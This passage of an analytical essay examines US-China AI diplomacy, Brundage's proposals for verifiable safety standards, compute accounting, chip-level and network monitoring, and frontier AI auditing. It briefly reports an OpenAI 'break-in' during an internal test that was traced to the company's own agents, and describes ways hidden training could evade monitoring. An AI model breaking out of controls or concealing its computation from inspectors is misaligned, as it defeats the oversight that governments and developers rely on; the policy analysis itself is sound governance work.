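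If Fearon is right, coming second is not the strategic defeat that Helberg and Aschenbrenner feared, and there is less reason to accept danger for the sake of speed. But his argument has limits, because a country could use superior AI to hack its rivals, dominate industries or control its own people without risking a nuclear war. Anthropic worries about repression and hacking as well as the military balance. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, a danger that an American lead would not remove.

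### The case for talks

Brundage and Werner want Washington to compete hard while assuring Beijing that American AI is not a threat to the Communist Party's rule. If Chinese leaders saw it as one, they might neglect safety, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan or merge China's AI companies into a national champion. They could also build an enormous data centre, using 5 to 10 gigawatts, much faster than the United States could. In April 2025 Brundage and Werner did not think Beijing saw AI this way yet, and they wanted talks to start before China mobilised its industry.

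It is hard to make such an assurance credible while restricting chips to slow China down. Brundage and Werner rely on the precedent of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear advantage for decades but also signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines. They also suggest that Washington pay to fix security flaws in open-source software. This would protect Chinese users as well as American ones, and so show good intentions at some cost.

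Brundage proposes that the US and China measure and reduce the ability of models to help make biological weapons, share what they learn about keeping AI under human control, and agree on rules for military AI so that neither side escalates a conflict by accident. He and Werner admit that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined", so some of what one side shared might help the other compete.

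They thought President Trump was better placed to make such a deal than many people assumed. In his first term he had sought agreements based on shared interests, and he seemed less concerned than his predecessors with defending a liberal international order, which had long caused friction with China. He had also called AI "the rabbit that gets away", and they took this as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control.

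Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer recalled in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote at the airport on his way home, Brundage welcomed Vance's call to protect AI and chips from theft, and noted that Vance had also said safety could not be thrown aside entirely. He read the speech as leaving room for light rules aimed at extreme risks, but did not discuss what the speech meant for talks with China. About a year later, Platformer reported that a powerful new model had led officials to reconsider their scorn for AI safety.

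### Would Beijing use talks to gain time?

Many China hawks expect Beijing to talk about safety while its laboratories catch up, and Washington to hold back to avoid upsetting the talks. Their best evidence is China's behavior outside the talks. Anthropic calls Chinese evasion of export controls "an open secret". It also notes that Chinese officials and state media dismiss the controls as futile, while executives at Chinese laboratories call the shortage of chips a main constraint. Anthropic suspects the officials of trying to influence American policy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first AI dialogue under Trump took place within trade negotiations. This gives hawks another reason for suspicion, because Beijing could offer cooperation on safety in return for more chips.

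None of this shows that Beijing is stalling in talks about safety. Chinese companies have evaded American rules that China never accepted, which is a reason to check China's promises but weak evidence that it would break them. Talks gain time for China only if the United States slows down while they continue. Brundage and Werner don't ask it to slow down, and they warn against "naively trusting Chinese overtures on safety". Washington hasn't slowed down so far, and its remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who say that talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

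The hawks' objection is stronger against an agreement to slow down, because the United States would lose ground if China cheated. The main question is then whether inspectors could catch cheating.

Anthropic supports dialogue now but thinks it works best when the United States is far ahead. It hopes the United States will have secured that lead by 2028, but it also expects transformative AI by then. If the US and China put off serious talks until that point, they would have had no practice at handling a crisis together.

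### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without reaching any joint commitment. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety.

The US and China went further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, setting up a regular dialogue and agreeing to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails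 because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is much broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but also vaguer, since a person who approves a computer's choice of target in two seconds is arguably involved. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,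 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. It is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. It addresses two of Brundage's concerns, loss of control and accidental escalation. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on developers noticing trouble quickly, since Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing about the July break-in until OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

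## What an agreement would require, and how compliance could be checked

The incident channel that the US and China agreed to create requires little of either government, because neither has to prove anything about its own AI. Brundage wants common rules and ways for each country to check that the other follows them. His chapter in Kreps and colleagues divides the task into standards, verification (how the parties check one another) and incentives. He thinks a serious effort on all three would cost very little compared with what companies are spending on AI.

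### Rules that both rivals might accept

Brundage looks for rules that the United States and China would each want the other to obey, even if they don't trust each other. He proposes keeping AI under human oversight, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its systems. He also wants minimum security standards for perhaps the five to ten most capable projects. The two governments will keep hacking each other, but neither wants a terrorist group or a small state to steal a frontier model.

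His other proposal would limit the help AI gives to people trying to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. One version is a test that compares the cost of getting dangerous expertise with and without AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker could get this expertise for $100,000 without AI. If independent testers can get the same help from a model for $5,000, the model fails, and its developer has to give notice before releasing it. Brundage expects widely available AI to have such abilities eventually, so the rule is meant to give societies time to prepare.

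Testers at least have something to measure under the cost test, but they won't under the rule on human oversight until governments agree which decisions a person must make.

### Making cheating a bad bet

A country that met the standards could buy the newest chips and get early access to some of the commercial benefits of AI. One that broke them, or left the inspection scheme, could lose its chip supply, and the supplier might switch off chips it had already sold. The other penalties Brundage proposes include tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans and full embargoes, and he wants a clear trigger for each.

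The less likely inspectors are to catch cheating, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. In the earlier example of two developers, each still gained a net 0.5 points by going fast when a disaster would mean a loss of 5 points for each. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d and the penalty is P points, a developer no longer gains by cheating once d × P exceeds 0.5. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 points if inspectors catch one case in four, and 10 points if they catch one in twenty. This assumes that the penalty arrives before the cheating developer has gained a decisive advantage, which people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly have reason to doubt.

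In extreme cases, such as AI that helps spread weapons of mass destruction, Brundage would have a coalition of complying states threaten military action. Although this resembles the preemptive war he fears, he argues that the coalition would be enforcing a well-defined standard that a state had broken, whereas preemptive war arises partly because no such standard exists. A state could end the coalition's threat by obeying the rules, an option it lacks when a rival fears its progress.

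The distinction holds only if other countries believe the evidence of a breach. A strike based on one government's secret intelligence would look like preemption to everyone else. Threats of force are also not very credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. The main penalties between those two would be economic, and the United States largely controls the one Brundage stresses most, cutting off access to chips. China could not switch off American data centres, so it would need some other penalty it could impose before such a deal looked fair.

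### What chips reveal

Verification starts with chips because inspectors can count them, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. A handful of companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, dominate the supply of advanced chips. Large data centres are also expensive and conspicuous, and they use a lot of electricity. Each chip can do only so many operations a second, so the number of chips a country has limits how much it can compute. A separate Chinese supply chain would make counting harder, but Brundage thinks it would remain possible as long as advanced chip factories cost so much to build.

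Even a perfect map of the world's chips would not show who controls them, since a company can rent a data centre abroad. It also would not show what the chips are computing, and Brundage doubts that signs visible from outside would be enough to distinguish military from civilian work. The map would also miss improvements in algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, and Brundage offers no direct way to measure those. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose restricting the research behind such improvements and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much more intrusive than tracking chips.

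To check how chips are used, Brundage suggests compute accounting. The owner of a large block of chips shows what they did over a given period, and any use the owner cannot explain is called dark compute. Tamper-resistant hardware could confirm that an AI system had not changed since its last test, auditors could examine the software, and inspectors could visit the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also relies on several layers of checks. It explains that testing public products is not enough because a state might never release the AI it uses for cyberattacks or disinformation.

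### How much 5 percent could hide

Brundage wants to reduce dark compute to "acceptable levels" but does not say what they are. Suppose a country has one million AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that on average. Inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the other 50,000 chips perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

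California's SB 53 treats a model as frontier AI if its training took more than 10^26 operations, so the hidden chips could train one in about two months. To prevent anyone from training one in secret within 90 days, inspectors would have to account for all but 32,000 chips, or 3.2 percent. Over a full year, the limit falls to about 8,000 chips, less than 1 percent.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt progress toward superintelligence, propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. The 50,000 hidden chips would pass the 10^24 limit in 14 hours. In a little over two days, they could match the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues estimate went into DeepSeek's R1.

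Whether 5 percent is acceptable depends on what the agreement is for. The declared chips in this example can do 19 times as much work as the hidden ones, so a secret project would be unlikely to overtake an open one through computing power alone. That may be enough for an agreement that only has to stop a cheat from taking the lead, but it is far from enough for a ban on all models above a certain level. The example also assumes that the hidden chips can work together efficiently, which is harder if they are scattered across many sites.

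### Which checks are ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of these methods. Brundage is one of its many co-authors, who do not all endorse every claim. The study is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. The table gives its conclusions on six kinds of agreement.

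| Agreement | Checkable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
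| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of what Brundage wants to regulate happens in data centres, so on this assessment the two countries could not have verified it in 2025. Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work could change that. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to design, manufacture and install in large numbers, and a rival could not easily confirm that they had no hidden purpose. Separate devices, such as ones placed in network equipment, might take only several months because they can be simpler and both sides can inspect them. Installing them at scale would still require more research.

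In one design, a device on the data centre's network turns all the traffic into short strings of characters, called cryptographic commitments, which reveal nothing about the contents. The inspecting country keeps the strings. Later, the country under inspection sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the strings, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result, so the inspectors never see the model or the data. Both sides would have to watch the hardware continuously to make sure nobody bypassed the device.

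An alternative uses "confidential computing", a feature of some leading chips that lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. It could be adopted faster because the chips already exist. But in December 2024 Brundage noted that a full-size commercial model would not fit in the protected part of a chip.

### From proposals to prototypes

Demand for such tools grew in 2026. In a letter on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down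 if they chose to, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Fortune (2026) reported that a slowdown would need proof that every company was following the same rules.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a reply from the engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that such tools might check. One is that a data centre is only running existing models, not training new ones. Another is that the model in use is the one that passed its safety tests. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest, and it is testing a system on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a trial in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes.

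Researchers are also testing parts of the system separately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach, recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electrical current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, which might reveal what the chip is doing. In some of the published recordings, the experimenter hid training inside work declared as serving a model to users. Inspectors checking a whole country would have to catch this kind of cheating across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owner was trying to fool them.

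Simpler methods are available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes many people and does not provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video tours in which an auditor directs the camera around a data centre to confirm that restricted chips are still there. Using such methods would help export enforcement immediately and give governments experience for a later treaty.

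### Auditing the companies

Since leaving OpenAI, Brundage has spent much of his time on whether outsiders can verify what AI companies say about their own safety. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that develops methods and standards for independent audits. It plans pilot audits but does not aim to become a large auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that he hoped audits would help defuse an AI arms race by assuring competitors that nobody was getting ahead by cutting corners. AVERI's backers include some current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and several of those companies offered it free use of their models.

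*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, their decision-making and the AI they use internally. OpenAI's July break-in supports this, because it began during an internal test that an audit of public products would have missed. The paper defines four levels of assurance. It recommends level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and the paper describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

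That is a serious problem for an agreement between rivals. A company that hires an auditor usually wants to pass honestly, or at least to keep its customers. But if either China or a rival government suspects the other of running a secret programme, they need something close to level 4. Audits also go out of date, since a model can change within days of an inspection.

Domestic law could still build up the auditing profession. Illinois's SB 315 provides for auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a federal bill would also have auditors judge whether the framework is good enough, though its text included no way to make a company act on their advice.

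### The "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, think no inspection scheme for AI itself is likely to work. They argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread across the whole economy. Inspectors could tell them apart only by examining algorithms, data and plans that no government would show a rival. Governments could tolerate nuclear inspections because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore call proposals for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, "fundamentally flawed".

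One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. The proposal draws on the history of long-range missiles and space rockets, which began with similar launch arrangements. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets.

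Brundage's proposal avoids part of their objection, though he does not answer them by name. He accepts that nobody can police every AI system and wants to check only the frontier. Several of his standards also apply regardless of who is using the model. An inspector can test whether a data centre's model can be stolen or will help design a pathogen without knowing whether the data centre belongs to the army. A country would still need to prove it followed a rule without revealing how its AI works, which the neutral data centre is meant to make possible.

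Vaynman and Volpe are right about the present, since Harack and colleagues also found that rules on computing in data centres were not yet verifiable. But their conclusion that the barriers are insurmountable depends on disclosure being unavoidable, and researchers have at least a plausible way to avoid it. The main question is whether Washington and Beijing would trust a jointly built data centre with their most valuable secrets, and no technical test can settle that. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest for weapons. Harack and colleagues expect rules of the kind agreed in Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, to remain hard to check.

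### Cheating, and the lesson of Iran

Brundage acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and "blatantly violated" it. But he argues that the norm against biological weapons still seems to have slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists, and that controlling frontier AI is more promising than controlling biological knowledge. The convention had no inspectorate, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a data centre full of advanced chips. His argument is good for training the largest models but weaker for a stolen or copied model, which needs far less equipment to run than to train.

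In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in June 2025 while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But war came even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran. Inspectors who do their job well still cannot decide what to do about a country that rejects the rules.

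Brundage also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. For AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the top thousand, and they might not notice that a company had disabled a safety feature because it slowed down automated research. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, to give other countries time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds, though he says nobody knows. He hopes trustworthy AI systems could act as auditors and watch for these changes, but current systems are not reliable enough.

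Later events in Iran also complicate his proposal to use force as a last resort. Days after his post, American and Israeli strikes dealt "a major blow" to international inspection as well as to the nuclear programme, according to Rauf (2025) in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* A year later, Defense One (2026) reported that Vance had said Iran agreed to let inspectors return, and that Iranian officials denied it. A coalition that attacked a country's data centre to enforce safety standards might likewise lose its best source of information about what that country did next.

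### One project instead of many

Brundage considered merging competing AI projects before he settled on common standards for them. In December 2024, two months after dismissing existing proposals for a "CERN for AI" as vague, he sketched his own in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. The proposal would create a civilian collaboration to first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work out how to make AI safe, then develop AI far beyond human ability, and finally share its benefits with the world. Companies and countries would join gradually. For example, one company might contribute 1 percent of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 percent.

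Unlike the commission's Manhattan Project, this has global and civilian aims, though Brundage expected both projects to need similar security. He was unsure what to do about military AI. He wanted the United States to lead, with its close intelligence allies and the main chip-making countries involved early. China would probably join later, but he wrote that its role "can't be postponed for too long". He thought both countries might take part if the first stage, on security, was effective and open enough to earn trust.

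Part of the appeal was that one project "far ahead of the others" could take its time over safety. This resembles Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead, and it is in tension with Brundage's argument, from February 2025 on, that no country could monopolise advanced AI.

The two positions are compatible if China joins the project, because no major rival is then left to catch up, but they conflict if it stays out. In that case, Brundage relied on the collaboration's larger pool of talent and on dividing its technical secrets among staff so that no single leak would reveal too much. But in February he argued that the United States had no secret ingredient to protect, and even in December he thought China might compete with the West in compute within several years.

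Bringing China into a single joint project would not remove the need for verification. Harack and colleagues rate pooled resources as easy to check, but partners can check only how the project uses what they contribute. Each government would still want to know whether the other was running a second project at home. By September 2025, Brundage's chapter had replaced the single project with "competitive coexistence", in which companies and countries keep their own AI and submit to common rules. That fits his later view better, but its outcome depends on checks that engineers are still testing on racks of chips as of December 2026.
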